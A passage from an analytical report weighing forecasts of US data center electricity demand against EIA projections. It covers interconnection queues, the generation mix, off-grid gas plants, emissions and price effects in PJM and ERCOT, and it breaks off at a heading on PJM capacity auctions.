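This is unlikely. If load grew at the EIA's 1.9% a year through 2027, it would have to grow by 7.5% to 8.4% a year from 2028 to 2030 to reach the industry's totals. The increase over those three years would be more than 1,000 billion kWh, about a quarter of current US electricity use. Wilson and colleagues put growth at 7.4% a year in the 1960s, when air conditioning was spreading and the grid was far smaller.

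Growth so far has also been slower than the industry forecast. At 5.2% to 5.7% a year, electricity use would rise by 460 to 510 billion kWh from 2025 to 2027, about three times as much as the EIA expects. In the first half of 2026, retail sales grew by only 1.2%, and even commercial sales grew by only 3.3%. The EIA's November forecast is for consumption to grow by 2.1% in the full year. The utilities could still be right about 2030, but only if growth in later years is faster than they forecast.

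### Which projects count

EPRI is unusually open about which projects it counts. Its scenarios for 2030 differ in the share of projects that open at each stage of development:

| Scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Data centers' share of US electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Most | 25% | None listed | 9% |
| Medium | All | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | All | All | 30% | 17% |

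In EPRI's scenarios, data centers would use about 380 billion kWh in the low case and 790 billion in the high one, compared with 177 to 192 billion in 2024. The highest estimate is about twice the lowest, even though EPRI looks only four years ahead and uses the same list of projects for both.

The high scenario is close to the utilities' own forecasts. It adds about 600 billion kWh of annual demand from 2024 to 2030, or about 86 GW of new peak demand at a load factor of 80%. Wilson and colleagues found that utilities expect roughly 90 GW from data centers by 2030. The utilities' combined forecast is therefore plausible only if nearly every project in construction or advanced planning opens, along with many in early planning.

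Grid Strategies itself doubts the figure. "We think the data center number is too high," Wilson told Latitude Media. His team compared it with two others. The investment bank TD Cowen had projected 65 GW of new demand by 2030 from expected chip shipments, and the research firm Cleanview was tracking about 60 GW of data centers due to open before the end of the decade. The team concluded that utilities were overstating data center growth by about 25 GW, or 40%. Without the excess, national peak demand would still grow by 141 GW, or about 3.2% a year. The correction therefore removes less than a third of the gap with the EIA's growth rate.

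Some of the remaining gap comes from customers other than data centers. Wilson and colleagues attribute about 30 GW of the 166 GW to factories, 10 GW to oil, gas and mining, and 30 GW to everything else, including electric cars and heating. Texas has about half of the industrial growth, and 8 GW of that is for making hydrogen, which depends heavily on federal policy. The EIA expects much less growth from these customers, at least until 2027.

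Utilities can also leave data centers out of their forecasts. PacifiCorp, which serves parts of six western states, no longer includes new ones because it expects them to arrange their own power. The EIA's national total would include that electricity.

### Interconnection queues

An interconnection queue includes far more projects than anyone expects to be built. ERCOT had an estimated 474 GW of requests when Governor Abbott ordered his audit in August (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). That is more than five times the Texas grid's record demand. If all of it were built and ran at an 80% load factor, it would use about 3,300 billion kWh a year, nearly four-fifths of US electricity use in 2025. A single Texas utility, Oncor, had a pipeline of nearly 300 GW (Penrod, 2026, *Oncor weighs impact of Texas data center freeze*).

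Estimates of what will be built in Texas are far lower. S&P Global (2026) projected in July that data center demand in ERCOT would rise from about 2.2 GW in 2025 to 4 GW in 2026.

| Measure for the ERCOT grid | GW |
|---|---|
| Requests to connect, August 2026 | 474 |
| Most that could qualify for Batch Zero, the first group study | 200 |
| Amount that officials thought most likely to be built by 2032 | 65 |
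| Growth in summer peak from all causes, 2025–2030 | 53 |
| Data center demand in 2030, by S&P Global's projection | 8 |

A news report could cite any of these figures as the demand that data centers will bring to Texas, yet the largest is about 60 times the smallest. S&P Global's figure looks low next to the others, and even next to the EIA's reduced forecast for the region. S&P Global projects that ERCOT's data centers will add 4 GW in the four years after 2026, or about 35 billion kWh a year if they ran constantly. The EIA expects the four-state region around Texas to add 29 billion kWh in 2027 alone, though that includes all customers.

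Queues are so long partly because developers apply in several places for one campus. They need a lot of power quickly, don't know which utility can supply it first, and lose little by asking several. If a developer asks three utilities for 1 GW each, the national total rises by 3 GW, though the developer will build at most one of the sites. Other applicants have no customer for the data center and may not have the money to build it, but a place in the queue could make their land more valuable. The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group, cites both practices as reasons to distrust utility forecasts, and points out that utilities use those forecasts to justify investing in power plants and the grid.

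A careful utility discounts the requests by estimating what share of the projects will open, how much of the requested power each will use at its peak, when service will begin, how quickly demand will ramp up, and what the load factor will be. Georgia Power's model also includes the chance that a customer will choose another utility.

Small changes in these estimates have a large combined effect. Suppose a utility has 10 GW of requests and expects 30% of that capacity to open and use 70% of its requested power at peak. Its forecast rises by 2.1 GW, or about 15 billion kWh a year at a load factor of 80%. If it instead expects 50% to open and use 90% of its requested power at peak, the forecast rises by 4.5 GW, or about 32 billion kWh a year. Both sets of numbers are invented but plausible, and the second leads to more than twice as many new power plants.

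Past experience is little help in choosing between these forecasts. *Forecasting for Large Loads* (Wilson and Meyer, 2025) identifies the lack of historical data on large customers as a central difficulty, and many utilities rely on professional judgment. No national record shows what share of data center requests led to a working data center. Proposed power plants, which have their own queues, have had low completion rates in many regions. For Texas, the officials' estimate of 65 GW by 2032 is about 14% of the 474 GW requested.

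Utilities have begun to make speculative requests for power expensive. Under a tariff that Ohio regulators approved in 2025, new data centers above 25 megawatts must pay for up to 85% of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less. Dominion proposed that large customers in Virginia post collateral of $1.5 million per megawatt, with some exemptions. A developer would have to post $1.5 billion to reserve 1 GW, which should discourage developers from only holding a place. As such rules spread, queues could shrink a great deal even if all the data centers that would have been built still are.

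### The EIA's projections to 2050

The EIA's long-range outlook shows even slower growth than its short-term forecast. The *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), published in April, projects that electricity use will grow by 0.9% to 1.6% a year through 2050, compared with 2.1% a year over the past five years. Total growth over the 25 years would be between 25% and 50%, while the utilities expect about 30% by 2030.

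The range comes from 11 cases, each a run of the agency's energy model under different assumptions. The Counterfactual Baseline keeps the laws and regulations of December 2025 in force until 2050. Six cases raise or lower economic growth, oil and gas supply, or the cost of zero-carbon technology. Three remove environmental rules for power plants, vehicles, or both. The High Electricity Demand case assumes faster growth in data centers.

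The EIA renamed its Reference case the Counterfactual Baseline, without changing the method, because readers often mistook it for the agency's "preferred, safest, or most likely case". In a press release (EIA, 2026), administrator Tristan Abbey called the outlook "a product suite for alternative futures analysis, not a set of predictions". Only the STEO, with its two-year horizon, is a forecast in the ordinary sense.

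A forecaster who expected the government to repeal a rule would leave it out, but the EIA has to keep it in the baseline. The baseline includes the 2024 emission standards for cars and trucks, and electric cars make up as much as 46% of the cars on the road in 2050. In the case without those standards, the share is about 18%, and electricity sales are 9% lower than in the baseline.

In the EIA's case descriptions, the data center assumptions for the baseline and the High Electricity Demand case differ mainly after 2040.

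| In 2050 | Counterfactual Baseline | High Electricity Demand |
|---|---|---|
| Servers of all types | 60 million | 113 million |
| AI servers' share of all servers | 30% | 60% |
| Growth in the number of AI servers after 2040 | Linear | Exponential |
| Extra efficiency gains after 2040 | Power draw falls 10% every three years | None |
| Electricity used by servers | About 445 billion kWh | 818 billion kWh |

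A 10% reduction every three years adds up to about 30% over the decade. The case descriptions also list server use of 800 and 1,440 billion kWh for the two cases but don't explain why these figures differ from the published results. The figures may be inputs that the model later scales down.

Even the EIA's High Electricity Demand case is low compared with other researchers' projections. In that case, servers use 818 billion kWh in 2050, while Smith and colleagues project that all data center equipment, including cooling, will use 521 to 843 billion kWh in 2030. Their projections also imply that about 39% of servers will be AI servers by 2030, while the share in the EIA's baseline is only 30% in 2050.

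The EIA also starts from a lower estimate of current use. Its *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026) puts servers at 7% of commercial electricity use in 2025, or about 105 billion kWh. Smith and colleagues' total for that year is 234 billion kWh, or about 160 billion for computing equipment alone after removing cooling and power losses at the 2024 average rate. Storage and networking explain some of the remaining difference, but probably not all of it.

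The long-range outlook is therefore weak evidence against faster growth in this decade. It is more useful for showing how much projected growth depends on the assumptions. Nearly doubling server use by 2050 raises the growth of total electricity use to 1.6% a year, about the same effect as raising economic growth from 1.7% to 2.2% a year.

### Spending and construction

Those who expect faster growth can point to money that utilities are already spending. S&P Global projects that US energy utilities will invest $259 billion in 2026, 29% more than in 2025, and about $276 billion in 2027. Its spending projections for 2026 to 2028 are about 9% higher than those it made in December 2025. Utilities would be unlikely to invest this much if they thought most of the new demand would never appear. But the spending also goes to replacing old lines and serving other customers. Utilities also base part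 of it on the same load forecasts that are in dispute, so it is stronger evidence that they believe those forecasts than that the forecasts are accurate.

Construction is better evidence of future demand than requests to connect to the grid, which developers may file just to hold a place in the queue. EPRI's range for 2030 is about 60% higher than the one it published in 2024, and EPRI attributes the increase mainly to a surge in projects announced or under construction over the previous 18 months. In its low scenario, which relies mostly on projects under construction, data centers use twice as much electricity in 2030 as in 2024.

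Utilities have also underestimated growth recently. In 2022 they expected the national peak to grow by 18 GW by 2025, but by 2025 they estimated the growth at 25 GW. But they made that error before developers began filing requests on today's scale, so it's a poor guide to whether utilities are underestimating growth now.

### Chips, turbines, opposition and financing

Evidence from 2026 has weakened what was once the strongest reason to doubt the utilities' forecasts, a shortage of chips. TD Cowen's projection of 65 GW dates from mid-2024. Smith and colleagues used newer shipment data, and their range for 2030 implies 41 to 87 GW of new peak demand after 2025, assuming a load factor of 80%. The utilities' 90 GW is just above the top of that range, so there may be enough chips for nearly all the data centers in their forecasts, if operators can find the power to run them.

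Power looks like the tighter limit. *Climate Considerations in the Era of AI*, a presentation by Scott (2026) of EPRI, reports that manufacturers of large gas turbines have sold out through the late 2020s, although some developers are turning to smaller turbines and engines. Howland reports that ICF found no spare capacity in PJM or ERCOT for demand growth beyond 2027. NERC cites delays in supply chains, grid connections and approvals. US companies built 888 miles of new high-voltage transmission lines in 2024, while a Department of Energy study called for about 5,000 miles a year, even without counting the recent growth in demand. Most of these shortages will restrict growth after 2027, so they cast more doubt on the utilities' forecasts for 2030 than on the EIA's for 2027.

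Greater efficiency is a weaker argument for slower growth this decade. Better chips and software held down data centers' electricity use in the 2010s. Both are still improving, but so far companies have used the savings to run more AI. Even a much more efficient server "would have to scale up really rapidly" to affect demand through 2028, Thomas Wilson of EPRI told E&E News. Operators have already ordered most of the equipment for the next year or two and will keep it running for several years.

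Local opposition became a serious obstacle in 2026. The Texas pause alone put about a fifth of BloombergNEF's national pipeline at risk of delay. Penrod reports that executives at Sempra, Oncor's parent company, supported the pause because they wanted lasting outcomes amid growing public opposition. Lutz (2026) writes in *2026 Q3 earnings roundup* that after the November elections, utility executives who had been promoting their data center pipelines began to emphasize other sources of growth and their concern about affordable power. This change of tone doesn't cancel any projects, but the same executives approve the load forecasts and now have less reason to publish high ones.

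The evidence on financing is mixed. Utilities were trying to reassure investors in November, but S&P Global's April projections show no cut in utility spending. They show spending leveling off, however, with growth of 6% in 2027 and less than 1% in 2028, the years when demand would grow fastest if the utilities' own forecasts were right. The flat figure for 2028 may only mean that companies haven't yet approved later projects, since the December projections also turned out to be too low.

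## Which power plants will supply the extra electricity?

The EIA forecasts that solar and wind farms will supply nearly all of the net increase in US generation through 2027. Coal plants will generate less, and gas plants will remain the largest source, with about 40% of the total. These are annual national figures, and in the mid-Atlantic region gas plants supply much of the growth. A rising number of data centers also run their own gas plants, which the EIA's surveys can miss.

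### The forecast mix

The October edition gives each source's share of generation as a whole percentage. The table multiplies those shares by the electric power sector's output in the November edition, about 4,275 billion kWh for 2025, 4,390 billion for 2026 and 4,440 billion for 2027. The shares seem to refer to that sector, since Argus Media (2026) reports 2025 gas generation of 1,702 billion kWh, which is 40% of the sector's output but 38% of total generation.

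| Source | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Change, 2025–2027 (billion kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 40% (1,710) | 40% (1,760) | 39% (1,730) | +20 |
| Coal | 17% (730) | 16% (700) | 15% (670) | −60 |
| Nuclear | 18% (770) | 18% (790) | 18% (800) | +30 |
| Wind | 11% (470) | 11% (480) | 12% (530) | +60 |
| Solar | 7% (300) | 8% (350) | 9% (400) | +100 |
| Hydropower | 6% (260) | 6% (260) | 6% (270) | +10 |

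The amounts in brackets are in billion kWh, rounded to the nearest 10. They can't be more precise because a share given as 11% could be anything from 10.5% to 11.5%, a range of more than 40 billion kWh. The growth in solar and wind and the decline in coal are too large to be explained by rounding, but the increases for gas, nuclear and hydropower are so small that any of the three could be flat or falling.

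In November the EIA expected solar's share of US electricity to reach nearly 10% in 2027 and gas's share to stay close to 40%. It still expected 15% for coal, 18% for nuclear and 12% for wind. One percentage point is about 44 billion kWh, but a small revision can change a rounded share by a full point. For example, coal's forecast share for 2027 went from 15% in August to 14% in September and back to 15% in October.

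### Capacity and generation

Capacity is the most power a plant can produce at any moment, and generation is the energy it produces over time. The link between them is the capacity factor:

capacity factor = generation ÷ (capacity × hours in the period)

A new gigawatt of solar capacity adds about 2.1 billion kWh a year and a gigawatt of wind about 3 billion, while a nuclear reactor of the same size, running more than 90% of the time, adds about 8 billion. The solar estimate is based on the EIA's November figures, which show capacity rising from 152 GW in 2025 to 183 GW in 2026, an average of about 168 GW over the year. At full power for all 8,760 hours, that capacity would generate about 1,470 billion kWh. The EIA forecasts about 350 billion, or 24% of that, a share known as the capacity factor. The same calculation gives about 34% for wind.

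Batteries store electricity from other plants and return somewhat less than they take in, so they add no generation. Statistics on new capacity still include them alongside power plants.

EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) reported in February that developers planned to add 86 GW of generating capacity in 2026. They had added 53 GW in 2025, the most since 2002.

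| Technology | Planned for 2026 (GW) | Share of the total | Possible output in a full year (billion kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 43.4 | 51% | 91 |
| Batteries | 24 | 28% | None |
| Wind | 11.8 | 14% | 35 |
| Natural gas | 6.3 | 7% | 55 at most |

The solar and wind estimates use the capacity factors above. The gas estimate assumes that the plants run constantly, which overstates their likely output because 2.8 GW of the 6.3 GW is combustion turbines that mostly run when demand is high. Even so, gas could supply a much larger share of the new electricity than its 7% share of the planned capacity.

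Texas leads with 40% of the planned solar capacity and 53% of the planned battery capacity. The largest project is SunZia, a 3.65 GW wind farm in New Mexico.

### What developers have built

Developers have fallen behind these plans. In November the EIA expected solar capacity to grow by 31 GW in 2026, 12 GW less than developers had planned in February. It expected wind capacity to grow by 10 GW, compared with the planned 11.8 GW. The delayed 12 GW of solar would generate about 26 billion kWh in a full year.

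Joule Post's *US Battery Storage Capacity Reaches 55.7 GW* (2026) reports that large batteries reached 55.7 GW at the end of September, with 18.2 GW added in the previous 12 months. Developers had installed a little over 40 GW in the five years to the end of 2025, starting from almost nothing, so roughly 14 GW of the total probably opened in the first nine months of 2026. To meet the February plan, they would need to add about 10 GW more by the end of December. They have scheduled 6.0 GW for December alone, but some of that will probably slip into 2027, because developers often use December as a placeholder for projects due "by the end of the year".

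The plans for 2027 are larger still. *As coal burn declines* (Walton, 2026) reports that the EIA expects the power sector to install more than 26 GW of batteries that year. *EIA: 83 GW of renewables and storage coming in 12 months* (Lewis, 2026) counts 82.7 GW of renewables and storage due within a year of the article's publication in September, while fossil fuel capacity shrinks. The EIA expects 13 GW of coal plants to retire by the end of 2027. Developers are also putting more of their batteries next to new solar farms, according to *The share of solar generation with co-located battery storage is increasing* (EIA, 2026).

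### Wind and solar's share of the growth

Wind and solar will supply 93.7% of the growth in generation through 2027, according to *PJM lags badly in renewable, battery buildout, consumers pay the price* (2026), from the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis (IEEFA). IEEFA is a research group that favors renewable energy, but the figures are the EIA's. In the August edition of the EIA's forecast, the power sector's output rises by 198.8 billion kWh between 2025 and 2027. Wind and solar account for 186.4 billion of that, hydropower for 9.5 billion, and coal and gas together for only 1.3 billion.

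The EIA cut its demand forecast in September, but in November it still expected gas, coal and nuclear plants together to generate about as much electricity as in 2025, so renewables would supply nearly all the growth.

The 93.7% is a share of net growth, however, so a fall in coal generation can hide a rise in gas generation. In September, the EIA forecast that solar generation would grow by 21% in 2026 and 18% in 2027, wind by 7% and 5%, and gas by 2% and 1%, while coal would fall by 8% and 6% (Utility Dive, 2026). Applied to 2025 output, these rates add about 124 billion kWh of solar, 58 billion of wind and 51 billion of gas by 2027, and remove 98 billion of coal. Wind and solar supply 78% of the increase from the three growing sources. By this estimate, new gas generation replaces about half of the lost coal generation, and wind and solar cover the rest as well as the growth in demand.

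The balance between gas and coal is also the least reliable part of the forecast, because many utilities can switch between them as prices change. In 2025, coal generation rose by 13% and gas generation fell by 4%, Utility Dive reported. The EIA expects the opposite in 2026 and 2027, partly because it forecasts that the price power plants pay for gas will fall by 19% in 2027. If gas stays expensive, coal plants will run more than the EIA expects. The EIA's past monthly coal forecasts were off by an average of 12.2%. An error that large over all of 2027 would be about 80 billion kWh, more than the decline in coal generation that the shares in the October forecast imply.

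The sources of new generation also vary by region. The September edition forecast that PJM would account for nearly 45% of the growth in US generation, with its increase coming mainly from gas in 2026 and from gas, coal and wind in 2027. Solar growth was concentrated in Texas and in the Midcontinent grid, which runs from the upper Midwest to Louisiana. ERCOT, the main Texas grid, was forecast to add 18 billion kWh of solar generation in 2026 and 20 billion in 2027. Solar farms in west Texas add to the national total, but they can't supply data centers in Virginia because the Texas grid has only weak links to its neighbors.

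### Which plants run at a given hour

About 4.2 GW of solar panels generate as much electricity in a year as a data center with a constant demand of 1 GW uses. The panels produce up to four times what the data center needs at noon in June, but nothing at midnight. Running it through a 14-hour winter night would take 14 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of stored energy, or 3.5 GW of batteries that last four hours at full power, and a cloudy week would take far more.

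The country has far too little storage to do this on a large scale. Voltgrid News' *EIA: US Battery Fleet Hits 55.7 GW* (2026) links to its November report that US energy storage had passed 200 GWh. The country uses that much electricity in about 25 minutes.

Batteries are still useful in the evening, when solar output falls faster than demand. On July 22, 2026, demand in ERCOT reached a record 91,089 megawatts at 6 p.m. Solar farms supplied 28,712 megawatts (31.5%), according to IEEFA, and other sources supplied about 62,000 megawatts. At the previous record, in August 2023, solar supplied 10,435 megawatts and other sources about 75,000 megawatts. Gas and coal plants therefore ran less at the 2026 peak than in 2023, even though demand was higher. As solar output declined that evening, batteries discharged heavily for more than an hour.

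Later at night, and during long calm or cloudy spells, gas and coal plants take over, while nuclear plants run steadily. In January the EIA expected gas, coal and nuclear plants to supply 72% of generation in 2027, down from 75% in 2025. It calls these sources dispatchable, meaning that operators can schedule their output regardless of the weather. Even if wind and solar supply all the growth in annual generation, the grid will rely on gas and coal plants during many of the hours when data centers run.

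Electricity from all plants mixes on the grid, so nobody can trace a data center's supply to one plant. A more useful question is which plants would run less without the data center. Solar and wind farms have no fuel costs and usually run whenever they can, so when demand drops, mostly gas and coal plants run less. Similarly, in the EIA's March scenario with faster demand growth, fossil-fueled plants meet most of the extra demand.

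By this reasoning, the forecast growth in data centers' electricity use, about 107 billion kWh on the central estimate given earlier, keeps a similar amount of fossil generation running that would otherwise have stopped. If gas plants that emit 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide (CO2) per kilowatt-hour supplied all of it, they would add about 43 million metric tons of CO2 a year. That figure may be too high over a longer period, because technology companies also sign contracts that help developers finance new solar and wind farms. It is hard to establish how many of those farms would have been built without the contracts.

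### Carbon dioxide emissions

In October the EIA forecast that US energy-related CO2 emissions would fall from 4.9 billion metric tons in 2025 to 4.8 billion in both 2026 and 2027. The November edition lists 4,916 million tons for 2025, 4,844 million for 2026 and 4,856 million for 2027.

These totals include fuel burned in vehicles, factories and buildings. Power plants emit only about 1.5 billion tons, a little under a third of the total, so total emissions can fall even when electricity use rises. The change in fuels also lowers emissions in 2026. The EIA expects US coal consumption to drop by 32 million short tons, and burning a short ton of American coal emits a little under 2 metric tons of CO2. That accounts for about 60 million of the 72 million tons by which emissions decline. Lower use of gasoline and diesel also contributes, in a year when the EIA expects the average gasoline price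 to rise from $3.10 to $3.91 a gallon. Mild weather also reduced the need for heating, with 7.6% fewer heating degree days than in 2025.

The EIA expects coal emissions to fall again in 2027, but it expects total emissions to rise slightly as diesel use recovers and commercial and industrial customers burn more natural gas.

The decline in 2026 only partly reverses the increase in 2025. EIA's *U.S. Energy-Related Carbon Dioxide Emissions* (2026) reports that power sector emissions rose by 58 million tons, or 4%, that year, as electricity demand and coal's share of generation grew. Total emissions in 2027 would still be 67 million tons above their 2024 level.

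### Power plants at data centers

Many developers no longer want to wait for a grid connection. In Northern Virginia, connecting a data center can take as long as seven years, according to *Bypassing the Grid*, a mid-2026 study by the research firm Cleanview. The study found 59 data centers with plans for about 90 GW of their own generation, of which only 2 GW was running. Three-quarters of the running capacity belonged to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, at its Colossus sites around Memphis.

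The numbers have risen quickly. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) cites later Cleanview figures of 4.9 GW running, 15.8 GW under construction and more than 115 GW planned. Part of the jump in construction may come from a change in counting. Cleanview listed 1.1 GW as under construction in June, and Thomas (2026), in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, wrote in October that the figure had roughly quadrupled. That would make it about 4.4 GW, well below 15.8 GW. The running capacity is less ambiguous and already exceeds the 2.8 to 3.2 GW that Cleanview had expected by the end of 2026.

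Other trackers count even more proposals. BloombergNEF had found 165 GW of proposed gas capacity alongside US data centers by November, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026). Martos's study for the research group Global Energy Monitor, *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, counted 378 GW of US gas plants in development, and Human Progress reports that 189 GW of that was for data center sites. Human Progress also quotes Thomas's estimate that only about 30% of proposed US gas plants have historically started operating. The rate could be lower for data centers' own plants, since many of the projects have no tenant yet.

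Nearly all of these plants run on natural gas. Large combined-cycle plants, which use a gas turbine's waste heat to drive a second turbine, are the most efficient kind, but the turbines they need are scarce. Developers are instead buying piston engines, truck-mounted generators, turbines derived from jet engines, and fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas without burning it. Thomas estimates that an AI data center can earn $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt, so opening a year early would earn far more than an efficient plant would save on fuel. Many projects add batteries because the power used by AI training can rise and fall faster than an engine can adjust its output. Developers usually add solar and wind later, if at all.

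These plants could add more than 200 million tons of CO2 a year if developers build all of the 97 GW that Cleanview had identified at the time, according to an AFP estimate in Gulf News' *AI data centers drive off-grid gas boom, rivaling Mexico’s power capacity*. That is about 13% of current power sector emissions, and Fortune (2026) put the possible increase at 20%. If developers complete only 30% of the capacity, in line with the historical rate, AFP's figure would fall to about 60 million tons.

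The EIA's statistics capture only some of this generation. A plant of 1 megawatt or more has to report to the agency's annual generator survey, and to its survey of generation and fuel use, only if the plant or the facility that contains it is connected to the grid. A data center with both turbines and a grid connection has to report, and the electricity it makes for itself counts as direct use. One that runs entirely off the grid does not have to report, so its electricity can be missing from both the generation and the consumption totals. Meta's 366-megawatt plant in El Paso, with 813 small gas generators, will run off the grid for its first five years.

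The EIA also lacks complete data on backup generators. Its survey often excludes them or captures them inconsistently, according to a February EIA memo that the Maine Attorney General (2026) and other states' attorneys general quoted in comments to the agency. The EIA asked for emergency clearance to collect data on the generators from 56 air permitting offices in the states, territories and Washington, DC.

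The November forecast also shows no sign of growth in on-site power. Total generation exceeds the power sector's generation by about 150 billion kWh in each year from 2025 to 2027, and a data center's own plant would normally count toward that difference. The EIA may still expect growth, because a plant that an energy company runs for a data center might count in the power sector instead.

If the 4.9 GW now running averages half its capacity, it generates about 21 billion kWh a year, or 0.5% of US consumption. In mid-2026, Cleanview projected 5 to 13 GW by the end of 2027, which would generate 22 to 57 billion kWh a year on the same assumption. For comparison, the EIA's November forecast shows growth of 154 billion kWh. If most of the new plants stay off the grid and the surveys miss them, US electricity use could be growing noticeably faster than the official figures show. The EIA's proposed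 data center survey could capture much of this missing electricity use, because it would go directly to data centers, whether or not they are connected to the grid.

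## What does the growth do to electricity prices and reliability?

Growing demand has raised electricity costs most clearly in PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid, where power plants have become scarce. Nationally, the EIA attributes most of the 2026 increase in wholesale prices to weather. Where plants and lines have spare capacity, a new data center can lower the average price that other customers pay. PJM has also failed twice in a row to buy as much capacity as its reliability standard requires, though much of the latest shortfall depends on data centers that may open late or not at all.

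### Wholesale, capacity and retail prices

The wholesale price is what utilities and other suppliers pay generators for energy, and it changes through the day. Because grid operators run the cheapest plants first, the most expensive plant they need usually sets the price for all of them. Suppose gas plants that charge $40 per megawatt-hour (MWh) can just meet demand on a hot afternoon. If a new data center forces the operator to start an oil-fired turbine at $200 per MWh, every generator earns $200 per MWh for that hour. At night, when many cheap plants stand idle, the same data center might not change the price.

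A capacity price is a payment to a power plant for being available when demand peaks, whether or not it runs. PJM sets the price by auction, years ahead, using a forecast of peak demand. A data center planned for 2028 can therefore raise capacity prices in 2026, before it has used any electricity. ERCOT has no capacity auction, so its generators have to recover their fixed costs from energy sales, and they depend heavily on a few hours of very high prices.

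Retail prices include both of these costs, along with power lines, maintenance and the utility's profit. Regulators and supply contracts usually fix retail prices for months or years, so a jump in wholesale prices raises household bills later and less sharply. New demand can also raise bills without any change in wholesale prices if the utility builds lines or substations and spreads the cost over all its customers.

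### The forecasts for 2026 and 2027

In October the EIA expected wholesale prices to average $52 per MWh in 2026, 11% more than in 2025, mainly because of extreme weather, particularly Winter Storm Fern and the hot summer. Prices at most trading hubs were fairly stable, but the agency expected them to rise 41% in PJM and fall 23% at the Mid-Columbia hub in the Northwest. The heat covered much of the central and eastern United States, so weather alone probably doesn't explain why prices rose so much more in PJM than in neighboring regions. Part of the reason may be that a grid with few spare plants has to use expensive ones sooner in bad weather.

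The EIA's November figures show the average residential price rising from 17.2 cents per kWh in 2025 to 18.2 cents in 2026 and 18.7 cents in 2027, increases of about 6% and 3%. A household that uses 10,000 kWh a year would pay $150 more in 2027 than in 2025.

The 11% increase in wholesale prices, to $52 per MWh, adds about half a cent per kWh, which is only part of the one-cent rise in residential prices in 2026. According to the EIA's May edition, quoted by Facilities Dive, East Coast utilities blamed fuel costs and spending on transmission, both to protect lines against extreme weather and to serve growing demand. The EIA expected residential prices in some of those areas to rise by as much as 7% a year.

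The largest price increases had already happened by late 2025. Utility Dive reported that average electricity rates for all customers rose 6.8% nationally in the year to November 2025, but 25.9% in Washington, DC, 20.3% in Pennsylvania and 18.6% in Ohio. All three are in PJM, where a ninefold increase in the capacity price took effect in June 2025. But the benchmark price of natural gas also rose 88.5% over the same 12 months, so the capacity price was not the only cause.

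PJM's wholesale bill grew from $43.5 billion in 2024 to $67 billion in 2025, Utility Dive reported. Capacity costs rose fastest, by 262%, but made up only about 16% of the 2025 total, compared with 60% for energy and 22% for transmission. These percentages imply that energy costs rose by about $13.6 billion and capacity costs by $7 billion to $8 billion. *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that the bill rose a further 46% in 2026, to $56.7 billion for the part of the year PJM's market monitor had examined by August. The monitor put data centers' share at 9%, or about $5 billion.

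### The EIA's scenario with faster demand growth

In March 2026 the EIA examined what would happen if data centers grew faster than it expected. It started from its February forecast, in which national load grows by 1.9% in 2026 and 2.5% in 2027. For regions with many new data centers, it made each year's growth rate 50% higher, which would raise ERCOT's average from 10% to 15% a year and PJM's from 3% to 4.5%. It added one percentage point to the growth rate everywhere else. The EIA kept the same power plants as in the February forecast. Because those plants would burn more gas, it raised the price that generators pay for gas by about $0.50 per million British thermal units (MMBtu).

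| Result | February forecast | Faster growth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in US gas generation, 2025–2027 | +29 billion kWh | +123 billion kWh |
| Change in ERCOT gas generation, 2025–2027 | +68 billion kWh | +105 billion kWh |
| Change in US coal generation, 2025–2027 | −68 billion kWh | −37 billion kWh |
| Average wholesale price in ERCOT, 2027 | About $47 per MWh | About $84 per MWh |
| Average at the other major hubs, 2027 | $48 per MWh | About $50 per MWh |

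Gas and coal plants together generate 125 billion kWh more in 2027 than in the February forecast. Gas provides three-quarters of the increase nationally, but coal provides more than half of it in PJM, the Midwest and the Southeast, where coal plants have spare capacity.

Outside Texas, the effect on prices is small. The average 2027 price rises by $2.60 per MWh in PJM, $3.00 in New England and New York, and $1.30 in California and the Southwest. Higher gas prices could account for nearly all of this increase. An efficient gas plant burns roughly 7 MMBtu of gas per MWh, so an extra $0.50 per MMBtu raises its cost by about $3.50 per MWh. The extra demand itself seems to add very little, because these regions can run existing plants for more hours.

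In ERCOT the price rises by $37 per MWh, or 79%. The Texas grid has only limited links to the Eastern and Western grids, where an operator that runs short can usually import power from a neighbor. So when demand nears the limit of what the plants on its own grid can produce, ERCOT has to use the most expensive ones. In the scenario this happens mostly in late summer, when air conditioning pushes demand to its peak and winds are usually weakest.

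A few such hours can sharply raise the average price for a year. On August 10, 2023, when ERCOT set a demand record, the price in the peak hour reached $4,477 per MWh, according to IEEFA. If 73 hours in a year were at that price instead of $30, the annual average would rise by $37 per MWh.

Texas prices in 2026 suggest that the model may overstate this risk. When ERCOT broke its demand record again on July 22, the price in the peak hour averaged $29.11, which IEEFA attributes to the growth in solar and batteries since 2023. The EIA had earlier predicted a 45% price increase at the ERCOT North hub for the year, mostly from summer price spikes, according to Electrical Contractor's *U.S. electricity prices expected to rise further in 2026*. By October, the agency was singling out PJM for a large increase instead. Still, one peak hour with low prices is weak evidence about a grid whose demand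 grows by 15% a year, especially for the hours after sunset.

The scenario holds the supply of power plants fixed, which leaves out equipment that can be added faster than a large plant. Batteries take less time to build than gas plants, and a data center can install its own engines or turbines. Some users would also use less electricity if the price reached several thousand dollars. Cryptocurrency miners in Texas already shut down in expensive hours because they would lose money by running. These changes would make prices rise less than in the scenario.

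Other omissions work in the opposite direction. The February forecast assumed that planned solar farms would open more or less on time, but many have been delayed. The scenario also covers only wholesale energy, so it leaves out capacity payments and the cost of new transmission lines, which are at the center of the dispute in PJM. The EIA chose its growth rates to test the grid and did not estimate how likely they were. Since the Texas connection pause, demand in ERCOT is more likely to fall short of the February forecast than to exceed it by 50%.

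### How PJM buys capacity

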